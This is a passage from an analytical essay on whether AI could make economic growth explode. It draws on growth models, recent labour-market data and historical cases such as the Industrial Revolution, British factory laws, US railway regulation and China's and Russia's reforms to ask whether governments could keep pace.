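Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". That is slow compared with Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy would double about every year. But most regulators would find growth of 13% a year very fast. The economy would double in under six years and become 2.7 times as large in the eight years it takes to issue a new American workplace safety rule.

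The American economy has so far not followed the path of the computer-industry simulation, which begins around 2020 with growth already above 4%. Actual growth in 2025 was 2.2%, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The simulation is better read as an experiment with extreme assumptions than as a forecast.

### How fast would the human tasks have to disappear?

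A simple relationship in Jones and Tonetti's model shows what the disagreement is mostly about. If the labour share stays steady, output per worker grows at roughly

growth in people's own productivity + x/(1−σ)

where *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As people do fewer kinds of work, more of them are available for each remaining task, which loosens the weak links. In the American data *x* has averaged 1.7%, so the number of human tasks has halved about every 41 years. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require it to halve in a little under four years.

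Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.2 makes little difference here; the human tasks would then have to halve about every three years. The speed at which machines take over the tasks that people still do matters far more. Davidson and colleagues' finding that automated research can outrun its bottlenecks also depends far more on that speed than on σ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes their result as showing that this could happen "in principle", and a model can show little more than that without evidence on how fast automation will actually go.

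Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people may still be needed for tasks such as comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The Bayesian Investor blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger thinks nearly all of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person.

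That seems the right place to look, but the evidence for such an early date is thin. It consists mainly of AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and some demonstrations of dexterous robots. A robot that handles objects well in a laboratory may still be far from able to rewire an old house, where every wall is different and a mistake can start a fire.

Economists and AI optimists also disagree about what counts as evidence. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a growth economist would have recognised all the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to decades of data, while optimists give most weight to the last three to five years. If AI has changed how research works, parameters estimated from older data may no longer apply.

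Coey proposes several changes to the model. The most important may be to let inventors choose what to work on. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, but inventors have reason to target a weak link, because its scarcity makes it expensive and automating it can be very profitable. Another change would let people and machines share a task. In the model, a machine helps with a task only by taking it over, but a nurse with good AI support might look after more patients at night even if nobody had automated nursing.

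Coey also suggests adding to the model digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI, and separating ideas about AI from other ideas so that AI could improve itself. He has not built this version, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". Most of his changes would speed up growth, but nobody knows by how much. For example, digital workers would help little if the remaining tasks were physical.

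### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder's estimate depends on machines doing everything. If people always have to do one task in twenty, growth would not explode in the long run, even if machines become unlimited in all the others. Jones and Tonetti point out that growth would instead fall to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they put at 0.5% a year.

The transition could still be turbulent. According to their ChatGPT estimates, people did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If that fell to 5%, with σ at 0.3 and today's labour share, output would be about 2.2 times as high if the displaced workers did nothing, and about 8.5 times as high if they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well. Reaching 8.5 times today's output within twenty years would mean growth of 11% a year, which officials would have to manage even if growth slowed afterwards.

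Some human work may also not be a weak link. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it can do without. Audiences might always insist on human musicians, for example, without holding up steel production. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In his model, the economy then automates all the bottleneck work, people may keep some supplementary work, and growth depends on how fast computing power expands. His conclusions apply to the long run, though, and depend on the assumption that AI will be able to do every bottleneck task.

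AI research has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and several uses of computing power. A laboratory with a million automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments, and if the supply grew slowly, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips. *What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill which imply that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But this assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and a shortage of chips for experiments is an obvious candidate.

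### Why adoption takes time

Even when a machine can do a task, firms may take decades to use it well. Electricity is the standard example. Power stations began selling it in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't finish switching to it until the 1940s, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. He relies on the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

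In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant redesigning the factory, so an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to wait until they wore out.

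The long-run growth record is another reason to expect gradual change. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the car, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next to do so. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. Although he predicts a slow transition, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

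In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on work that is easy to check and how well it does on open-ended work. If that gap persists, open-ended tasks are likely to be among the weak links. Tawil counts Kapoor and Narayanan among "the patient", who expect AI to change work over several decades, and Korinek among "the alarmed".

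The comparison with electricity is probably too pessimistic for office work. A firm that adopts AI for its accounts already has computers and an internet connection, and doesn't need to wait for a building to wear out. It still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, change its procedures and persuade its staff, and AI can help with only some of that. Robots are more like electric motors, because firms would have to buy them and often rebuild their workplaces around them.

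Competition could shorten the delay in both cases. A new firm designed around AI does not have to reorganise anything, and if its costs are much lower, older firms must reorganise too or close. Binder similarly argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that when countries and firms choose to grow slowly, competition makes that restraint unstable. The argument from competition is more convincing for software and manufacturing than for hospitals or schools, where licences and public budgets keep new competitors out.

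### What the economic data show so far

AI's abilities have recently improved much faster than anything in the economic statistics. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

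That is a very large rise in thirteen months, but a score of 41% does not mean that AI could replace 41% of remote workers. A freelance project has a clear end and a brief setting out what the client wants, whereas much of an ordinary job is working out what needs doing and getting colleagues to agree.

Most firms had noticed little effect from AI by early 2026. Storm cites a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany, in which around 80% reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those years mostly predate the agents that now do well on freelance projects, so the survey is better evidence of slow adoption of the older models than of the new ones' potential.

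National productivity figures are hard to interpret. American employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month in 2025 while output grew 2.2%, which looks like a jump in output per worker. But The Nightly notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Fortune (2026) reported in May that labour productivity and total factor productivity were moving in opposite directions. People can therefore argue that an AI boom has or has not begun, depending on which measure they choose.

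Layoffs are easier to count, but it is still hard to tell which ones AI caused. Goldman Sachs found that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others replace people without announcing it or just stop hiring. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend implied. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026.

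These figures rule out the claim that AI has already transformed the American labour market, but they are much weaker evidence against a transformation in the next few years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that earlier technologies showed up in economic data only years or decades after their arrival, once businesses had adapted. At the beginning, a large but delayed effect looks the same as a permanently small one. The share of firms reporting gains would probably change first, well before GDP.

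### Slow benefits and sudden harm

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones warns that they "may actually speed up the risks". Even enormous improvements to most links in a chain do little good while one weak link remains, but breaking a single link can disable the whole chain. In his example, a criminal could use an AI system with superhuman software engineering skill to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

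Software is 2% of GDP, and under Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only 0.9%. If an attack instead destroyed 90% of the economy's software services, output would fall by about half. That second estimate is very rough, because firms would improvise with paper and telephones, while panic could make things worse. But the loss would be far larger than any gain from better software, and it could happen in a day.

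Attackers could also move faster than the businesses they target. A bank may need years to adopt AI safely because it has to test the system, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Someone trying to break into the bank needs only one weakness and can start using a new model the day it comes out. Supervisors could therefore have only hours to respond, even in an economy that grows by 2% a year.

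## How did workers and governments fare when factories and railways arrived?

The British economy grew by 1.2% to 2.3% a year from 1770 to 1860, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). That is much slower than an economy that doubles every year or two. Even so, many British workers waited half a lifetime for better pay, and Parliament took decades to send inspectors into factories. Whether this is a warning about AI depends on why wages and laws lagged.

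### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that England's industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) checked this claim against modern estimates. He took output per worker from figures by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, and wages from Charles Feinstein's index of what manual workers' earnings could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

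Allen explains both periods with one model, in which machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. If better techniques allow a hundred workers to do what two hundred did before, they need roughly twice the machinery and buildings to do it, plus houses if they have moved to a town. Until that capital is provided, it is the scarce input, and its owners collect most of the gain. Allen estimates that the annual return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth.

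Those profits also ended the pause in wage growth. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Eventually there was enough capital for the new techniques, and further improvements then raised wages too. Population growth had prolonged the pause, because each additional worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared.

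Historians largely agree on how many shillings people earned, but they have argued for decades about what those wages could buy, because they disagree about prices, above all the price of bread. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, gave bread a much smaller share of the family budget than Feinstein had, partly on the evidence of a political pamphlet from 1734. He also inferred bread prices from wheat prices, because he suspected that the quality of loaves had declined. Allen, in *Pessimism preserved*, instead used the recorded price of a standard loaf whose quality was set by law, and his results were close to Feinstein's. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, review the dispute and side with Allen. Allen seems right about bread, since he used prices that people actually paid.

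Estimates of real wage growth depend on more than bread. Crafts notes that Clark's later figures imply a 46.5% rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) avoids guessing how many days labourers worked by studying people hired by the year, and its series rises by 35%. Crafts also corrected Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%, and found that Allen's own price index gives an 18% rise in wages, rather than the 12% Allen had quoted from Feinstein.

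Crafts makes the more damaging point that labour's share of national income hardly changed between 1770 and 1860. Living standards depend on wages relative to the price of bread and other necessities, but labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of what workers produced, such as cloth, which was getting cheaper. On that basis, Crafts puts labour's share at 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits rose from 17% of national income to 31%, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

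This weakens Allen's model, which he had calibrated on a falling labour share, though he reports that it works almost as well with Clark's wages, so it may still work if it is recalibrated again. The finding that living standards stalled holds up better. In Crafts's preferred series, real earnings rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830, while output per worker rose by nearly 10%. Both increases are small, and Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why productivity grew so slowly. The period is therefore a poor precedent for a technology that suddenly makes an economy much richer at its workers' expense, though some workers lost nearly everything.

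### The handloom weavers

In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours. Yarn became so cheap and plentiful that cloth production was limited by weaving, which people still did by hand at home. Weavers prospered, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite a common description of 1780 to 1800 as a golden age in which a weaver worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings.

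Handloom weaving was easy to learn and a loom was cheap, so large numbers of people took it up, including many former spinners. Then mill owners began to mechanise weaving as well.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Average weekly pay | Weavers in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 6s 3d | 56,000 |

A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

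Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse of handloom weaving mainly to the power loom, but the dates only loosely support that. Pay fell by nearly 60% between 1806 and 1820, when the country still had only 14,150 power looms, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall, since another 56,000 people took up the trade while pay was falling. Power looms later displaced the hand weavers. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand weaver, and by 1850 only about 40,000 handloom weavers remained.

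Most weavers kept working at home even though, by 1820, they were earning a fifth less than factory workers. Until the 1820s the cotton factories were not expanding fast enough to take them in, and those that did hire often preferred women and children, who could be paid less and were easier to control. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. At home they decided when to work, and could talk or sing at the loom. The historian E. P. Thompson described entering a mill as a fall in status from a "self-motivated man, however poor" to a servant.

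In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though they concede that nobody has identified when it did.

Weavers had few ways to make employers or the government respond to them. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law banned workers from bargaining together until 1824. Factory owners, however, in practice agreed not to hire people who had left a neighbour's mill. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force. Parliament repeatedly investigated the weavers' complaints but never granted the minimum rates they petitioned for. When a parliamentary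 committee reported in 1835, weavers' pay had been falling for thirty years.

### From the first factory law to the first inspectors

Children in the cotton mills slowly gained some protection. In 1784 a fever broke out at a mill belonging to Robert Peel, a manufacturer who later entered Parliament and whose son became prime minister. Peel grew concerned about conditions, and in 1802 he persuaded Parliament to pass the first factory law. It limited apprentices, who were often orphans sent to the mills by poor-relief authorities, to 12 hours of work a day. Apprentices numbered about 20,000 in 1800, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*.

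Local magistrates were supposed to enforce the law by appointing visitors to the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, they gradually stopped doing so, and the visitors they had appointed rarely reported. Most owners stopped registering their mills, though Peel was one of the few who continued. The law also did not cover children who lived with their parents, and mills were hiring more and more of them. A House of Lords committee documented the law's failure in 1819.

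Parliament responded that year by banning children under nine from cotton mills and limiting those under 16 to 12 hours of work a day. In 1831 it extended the 12-hour limit to everyone under 18. Neither law provided for paid inspectors.

The Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors for about 4,000 mills, as UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* recounts, and employers widely evaded it. An inspector with a thousand mills who visited three every working day would have needed more than a year to see them all. But the inspectors could impose penalties, and Parliament now had officials whose job was to find out whether its laws worked.

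Later laws came faster. In 1844 Parliament made owners fence off dangerous machinery and limited women to 12 hours a day. A bill limiting women and young people aged 13 to 18 to ten hours a day failed by ten votes in 1846 and passed in 1847. Some employers then kept their mills open longer by putting these workers on staggered shifts, which made it almost impossible to prove how long anyone had worked. Parliament stopped this practice in 1850 but lengthened the legal working day by half an hour in exchange, and the ten-hour day returned only in 1874, according to MyLearning's *Worsted Textiles in Bradford*. Parliament extended the rules to all factories with 50 or more workers in 1867. None of these laws limited the hours of adult men.

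Friedman divided the policy lag into stages, and in this case identifying the problem was easier than passing and enforcing a law. The law came 18 years after the fever, and it was another 31 years before anyone could enforce it. The cotton industry was also growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Raw cotton imports rose from 26 million lb a year in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s, or about 6% a year, so magistrates were soon responsible for a far larger industry than the one Parliament had legislated for in 1802.

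### American railways and the courts

In the United States, governments quickly noticed unequal railway pricing and passed laws against it, but then lost in court for a generation. After the Civil War, many Midwestern farmers depended on a single railway. Companies often charged them more for a short journey than they charged customers on competitive routes for a longer one, and gave secret refunds to large shippers. The Wabash railway charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, also in Illinois but 86 miles closer. Average freight rates were falling in these decades, so the dispute was largely about unequal treatment.

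Illinois passed a law restricting railway charges in 1871. The state's supreme court struck it down in 1873, and the legislature passed another the same year. By 1874 Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin had rate laws too. People called them the Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' association. Railway companies fought them in the courts and the legislatures. In 1877 the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Munn v. Illinois* that states could regulate businesses of this kind, but by 1878 Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had all repealed their strictest laws.

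The states then lost much of the power they had won. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that a state could not regulate the rate for a journey that crossed its border, even for the part inside the state. Congress was able to pass the Interstate Commerce Act within four months because its members had been drafting and debating bills since the 1870s.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" railway rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee them. The Act did not specify whether the Commission could set rates itself. The Commission assumed it could, and did so until the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that it had no such power. Another ruling that year made the ban on charging more for a shorter journey than a longer one almost useless. Between 1887 and 1905, railway companies won 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Court. The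 Commission could not set maximum rates until the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let it do so after a complaint and required companies to comply unless a court intervened.

| | Factory children in Britain | Railway rates in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Problem apparent | 1784 | about 1870 |
| First law | 1802 | 1871 |
| Failure of early laws confirmed | 1819 | 1886 |
| Regulator with usable powers | 1833 | 1906 |
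| Total lag | 49 years | about 36 years |

American railway companies had about 53,000 miles of line in 1870 and more than 220,000 by 1906. The American economy was growing by roughly 4% a year, faster than Britain's, though population growth accounted for about half of that.

Historians disagree about whether the eventual regulation was good. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway executives had wanted federal rules because competition was ruining their companies. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued that after 1906 the Commission held rates so low that railways could not invest enough. If Martin is right, the government acted too late and then overcorrected, like the badly timed stimulus Friedman described.

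### Polanyi on the speed of change

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued from cases like these that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". He added that governments can often influence the rate even when they cannot change the direction.

Polanyi's main example was enclosure, in which landowners fenced off common land and open fields, often to keep sheep. From 1489 the Tudor kings and queens passed laws against it. Polanyi thought these laws slowed enclosure, which gave people who lost their land time to find other work and kept a painful change from becoming a catastrophe. He disagreed with the many historians who had called the laws a failure because they did not stop enclosure in the end.

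The timing is at least compatible with this. J. R. Wordie estimated in *The Chronology of English Enclosure* (1983) that about 45% of England was already enclosed by 1500, and that landowners enclosed only another 2% in the sixteenth century and 24% in the seventeenth. But this does not show that the laws slowed enclosure in the sixteenth century. Landowners may have had less to gain from enclosing then, and the Crown often failed to enforce the laws.

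In Polanyi's second example, protection went wrong. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire decided to top up poor families' incomes according to the price of bread. When a large standard loaf cost a shilling, a labourer was to have 3 shillings a week, plus 1s 6d for his wife and for each child, so a family of four would get 7s 6d. If a farmer cut the wage from 6 shillings to 5, the parish raised its supplement from 1s 6d to 2s 6d and the family was no worse off. Polanyi believed that such subsidies spread widely, drove down wages and destroyed the incentive to work well, especially as workers could not legally form unions. In 1834 Parliament abolished most relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people, which in his view exposed them to a national labour market almost overnight.

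Later research contradicts much of Polanyi's account. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), Mark Blaug found that allowances were mostly a response to low pay and seasonal unemployment in the grain-growing counties, and saw little sign that they had caused either. Fred Block and Margaret Somers, who admire Polanyi, concluded in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003) that few places used the bread scale consistently. They also showed that the traditional story relied heavily on the royal commission behind the 1834 reform, whose members had largely made up their minds before they saw the evidence. Clark's series of builders' wages, which starts in 1209, shows that England had a labour market long before 1834. Allen, however, shares Polanyi's view that poor relief kept men in the countryside who might otherwise have moved to the towns.

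Polanyi argued more broadly that when markets expand quickly, society protects itself, for example through factory laws, unions and tariffs. He called this the "double movement". Factory and railway laws fit the pattern, but the case of the handloom weavers does not. American farmers, who could vote, got state railway laws within a few years. Mill children could not vote, but they had wealthy sponsors and public sympathy, and they got weak laws that improved over decades. The weavers had neither votes nor powerful allies, and their trade disappeared before anyone protected it. Protection seems to depend on who can demand it, and it was less automatic than Polanyi's theory suggests.

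### How much of this applies to AI?

The British economy roughly doubled between 1784, when fever broke out at Peel's mill, and 1833, when Parliament provided for the first factory inspectors. A new American workplace safety rule now takes about eight years. At growth rates up to about 9% a year, the economy would at most double in that time, so modern regulators would be no further behind than their British predecessors were. At 30% growth, they would be much further behind. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to modern governments, because the American agency already exists, whereas Parliament had to create factory inspection, and regulating advanced AI might also require new institutions.

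Wages may not recover under advanced AI the way they did after Engels' pause. In Allen's model, better techniques act like a sudden increase in the number of workers, and wages recover once investors have built enough capital to match. Advanced AI would also act like an increase in the number of workers, but investing in more chips and robots would add further to that number and to the competition people face. The investment that ended Engels' pause could therefore prolong an AI version of it. Wages might still rise if people kept tasks that AI made more valuable, as hand weaving became more valuable after spinning was mechanised.

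Acemoglu and Johnson explain the improvement after about 1850 differently. They credit technologies that created new tasks for people, in railways and engineering for example, together with unions and a wider right to vote. The wider vote cannot explain the early factory laws, since Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of working men until 1867, but it probably mattered more for what came later.

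Both explanations depend on employers still needing workers. Cotton factories employed about 90,000 workers in 1806 and 452,000 in 1862, by which time machines did nearly all the spinning and weaving. People still had to tend the machines, so a strike could stop a mill.

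## What happened to economies that were remade within a generation?

According to official figures, China's economy grew by about 10% a year between 1978 and 2010, roughly four times as fast as industrial Britain at its quickest. At that rate it doubled about every seven years, and by 2010 it was some twenty times its 1978 size. Annual growth ranged from about 4% in 1989 and 1990 to more than 14% in 1984, 1992 and 2007. Alwyn Young argued in *Gold into Base Metals* (2003) that firms had understated inflation, which added about 2.5 percentage points a year to reported growth outside farming between 1978 and 1998. But even growth of 7.5% a year would double an economy in less than ten years.

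The Chinese government nevertheless kept most of its means of steering the economy. Russia's government lost many of its own in the 1990s, while output fell. In the United States, growing imports from China were a small part of national spending but overwhelmed some towns for two decades. So the speed of growth alone is a poor guide to whether anyone stays in control.

### China kept its plan while it built a market

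China's leaders began with farming. Villages in Anhui province had divided collective land among households, which owed the state a quota of their crops and could keep or sell the rest. Officials let other places copy them, and by 1983 nearly all farm households worked this way. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), Justin Lin attributed almost half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change. In 1980 the government also opened four coastal zones to foreign investors, and it later extended the arrangement to other cities. Trying policies locally limited the harm from a failure to one area and let officials see what worked before they wrote national rules.

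The government then introduced dual-track pricing in industry. Suppose a steelworks has to deliver 100 tonnes a year to a toolmaker at a planned price of 200 yuan a tonne, while other buyers would pay 300. Abolishing the plan would transfer 10,000 yuan a year from the toolmaker to the steelworks. Under dual-track pricing, the toolmaker still gets its 100 tonnes at 200, but the steelworks can sell anything beyond that at 300, so it has good reason to produce any extra tonne that costs less than 300 to make. The toolmaker also has reason to save steel, because it can resell any it doesn't need at the market price.

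*Reform Without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 1997) showed that the plan then works like a fixed payment to the people who would otherwise lose from reform. Everyone makes new decisions at market prices, and nobody has to be worse off. As the economy grew, the planned part made up a smaller share of it. By 1991 about two thirds of retail sales took place at market prices, up from 3% in 1978.

The method requires a state that can enforce its plan, because the steelworks would earn more by selling the toolmaker's steel to someone else. Che and Facchini, in *Dual Track Reforms*, found that the method keeps its advantages only if the government controls both prices and quantities at the start. The Chinese government's control was imperfect, and well-connected officials bought goods at planned prices and resold them at market prices, which angered many people. When leaders announced in 1988 that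 they would free most remaining prices, households rushed to withdraw their savings and hoard goods. Inflation reached nearly 19% that year, and the government postponed the reform.

State ownership of the banks gave the government a quick way to slow or stimulate the economy. In 1994 consumer prices rose by 24%. The government restricted lending and investment, and by 1997 inflation was below 3% while output still grew by 9%. During the global financial crisis it told the banks to lend more, and they issued about twice as much new credit in 2009 as in 2008. Neither decision needed a vote in an independent legislature, which removed one source of delay.

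Hundreds of millions of people in China escaped extreme poverty, but the growth harmed many others. Reform began to leave people worse off when state employers cut more than 35 million jobs between 1995 and 2001. Over 150 million people moved from the countryside to work in cities, where the household registration system often excluded them from public schools and health insurance, so many left their children behind with relatives. The land-rights organisation Landesa surveyed villages in 17 provinces in 2011 and found that 43% had lost land to the authorities since the late 1990s. On average, local governments resold the land for about forty times what they had paid the farmers. The World Bank's *Cost of Pollution in China* (2007) put the damage from air and water pollution at up to 5.8% of GDP a year. Borrowing helped China through the financial crisis but continued long afterwards, and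 total debt outside the financial sector rose from about 140% of GDP in 2008 to roughly 250% a decade later.

These problems show that the people who suffered had little influence over the government, not that it had lost control of policy, since it could have corrected some of them earlier. Citizens could not vote the Communist Party out, and in 1989, after weeks of demonstrations over corruption, inflation and political freedom, the army killed hundreds of protesters, possibly many more. Workers had somewhat more influence through their jobs. In 2010 a strike at a Honda parts factory in Foshan halted the company's car production across China, and the strikers won substantial raises.

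South Korea followed a similar course earlier. Its output grew by 8 to 9% a year from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s. Park Chung-hee, a general who had seized power, took control of the commercial banks in 1961 and directed cheap credit to firms that met export targets. In 1987 mass protests forced his successors to accept free presidential elections, and workers held more than 3,000 strikes that year. The government loosened its control of finance in the 1990s before it had built adequate supervision. Banks and large companies built up large short-term debts abroad, foreign lenders demanded their money back in 1997, and output fell by about 5% the following year. The crisis came after thirty years of very fast growth, which suggests that the order of reforms mattered more here than the speed of growth.

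### Russia changed its rules while its state was weakening

The Soviet Union also tried a partial reform, but it didn't enforce its plan. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described the result in *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992). In the late 1980s the state let factories choose their customers more freely but still fixed the prices that state firms could pay. Private buyers could offer slightly more, so they got materials even when a state factory needed them more. Shortages spread through the supply chain.

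On 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin's government freed most prices in Russia. Shops had been nearly empty, and people held large amounts of money they could not spend. Goods reappeared, but prices more than tripled in the first month. By the end of the year, 10,000 roubles in savings could buy only what about 380 roubles had bought at the start, ignoring interest.

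| Year | Russian output | Russian consumer prices | Life expectancy of Russian men | Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | −15% | +2,509% | 62 | +14% |
| 1993 | −9% | +840% | 59 | +14% |
| 1994 | −13% | +215% | 57 | +13% |
| 1995 | −4% | +131% | 58 | +11% |
| 1996 | −4% | +22% | 60 | +10% |
| 1997 | +1% | +11% | 61 | +9% |
| 1998 | −5% | +84% | 61 | +8% |

Privatisation began in the same year. From October 1992 every citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in state firms, or sell it. By mid-1994 the government had transferred more than 14,000 medium and large firms to private owners. In most of them, managers and workers together received a majority of the shares, though the managers often ran the firm as they liked.

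In late 1995 the Russian government borrowed from domestic banks and offered shares in some of the country's most valuable companies as security. It did not repay the loans, so the lenders could sell the shares, often to themselves. The same banks had organised many of the auctions that decided who could lend. Oneximbank ran the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers, and won it with a bid of $170.1 million, when the minimum was $170 million. It rejected a rival bid of about twice as much.

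The Russian government meanwhile lost control of money and taxes. The central bank answered to parliament and lent freely to struggling factories while the finance ministry was trying to cut spending. Many firms stopped paying their workers, suppliers and taxes on time. By 1998 industrial firms settled about half of their sales by barter, which is hard to tax, and interest rates hardly affect firms that avoid using money. Russia is therefore a much clearer case of lost policy control than China.

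Death rates rose sharply in Russia. In *Russian mortality trends for 1991–2001* (2003), Tamara Men and colleagues estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more adults died in middle age over those years than would have died at 1991 rates. Researchers dispute how many of these deaths the reforms caused. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) linked them to mass privatisation, but Scott Gehlbach and John Earle (2010) found that the link disappeared after modest changes to the calculation. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) attributed a large share of the deaths to the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which had kept many heavy drinkers alive for a few more years. But despair and the price of vodka also affect how much people drink, so the reforms may still have caused some of these deaths.

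### Was Russia's reform too fast or too partial?

Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued in *Whither Reform?* (1999) that Russia had privatised its firms before it had competition, reliable courts or rules against looting by managers. New owners who doubted they could keep a company had good reason to sell its assets and move the money abroad. He pointed out that China had encouraged competition first and left large-scale privatisation until later.

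The economist Vladimir Popov, often counted on the same side, gives a different explanation. In WIDER Angle (2001), he wrote that Yeltsin's reforms were so costly because state institutions had collapsed, and explicitly not because of "shock therapy", the rapid freeing of prices and trade. By institutions he meant the ability to collect taxes, enforce rules and contracts, and keep order. *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* (Popov, 2007) compares 28 former planned economies and attributes much of the initial fall in output to inherited distortions and institutional collapse. It concludes that fast liberalisation made the fall worse where political circumstances had dictated the speed, but that further liberalisation helped once recovery began.

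Jeffrey Sachs, who advised Yeltsin's government, put more weight on what Russia had inherited. He and Wing Thye Woo pointed out in *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe, and the Former Soviet Union* (1994) that about 70% of Chinese workers had been in farming, so China could staff new factories without first closing old ones. By contrast, most Soviet workers already had jobs in state firms, many of which could not survive at market prices. Sachs also complained that Western governments refused Russia the kind of debt relief and financial support they had given Poland, and that lending by Russia's central bank undermined attempts to stabilise prices. On this view, Russia never completed the fast reform that people blame for its collapse.

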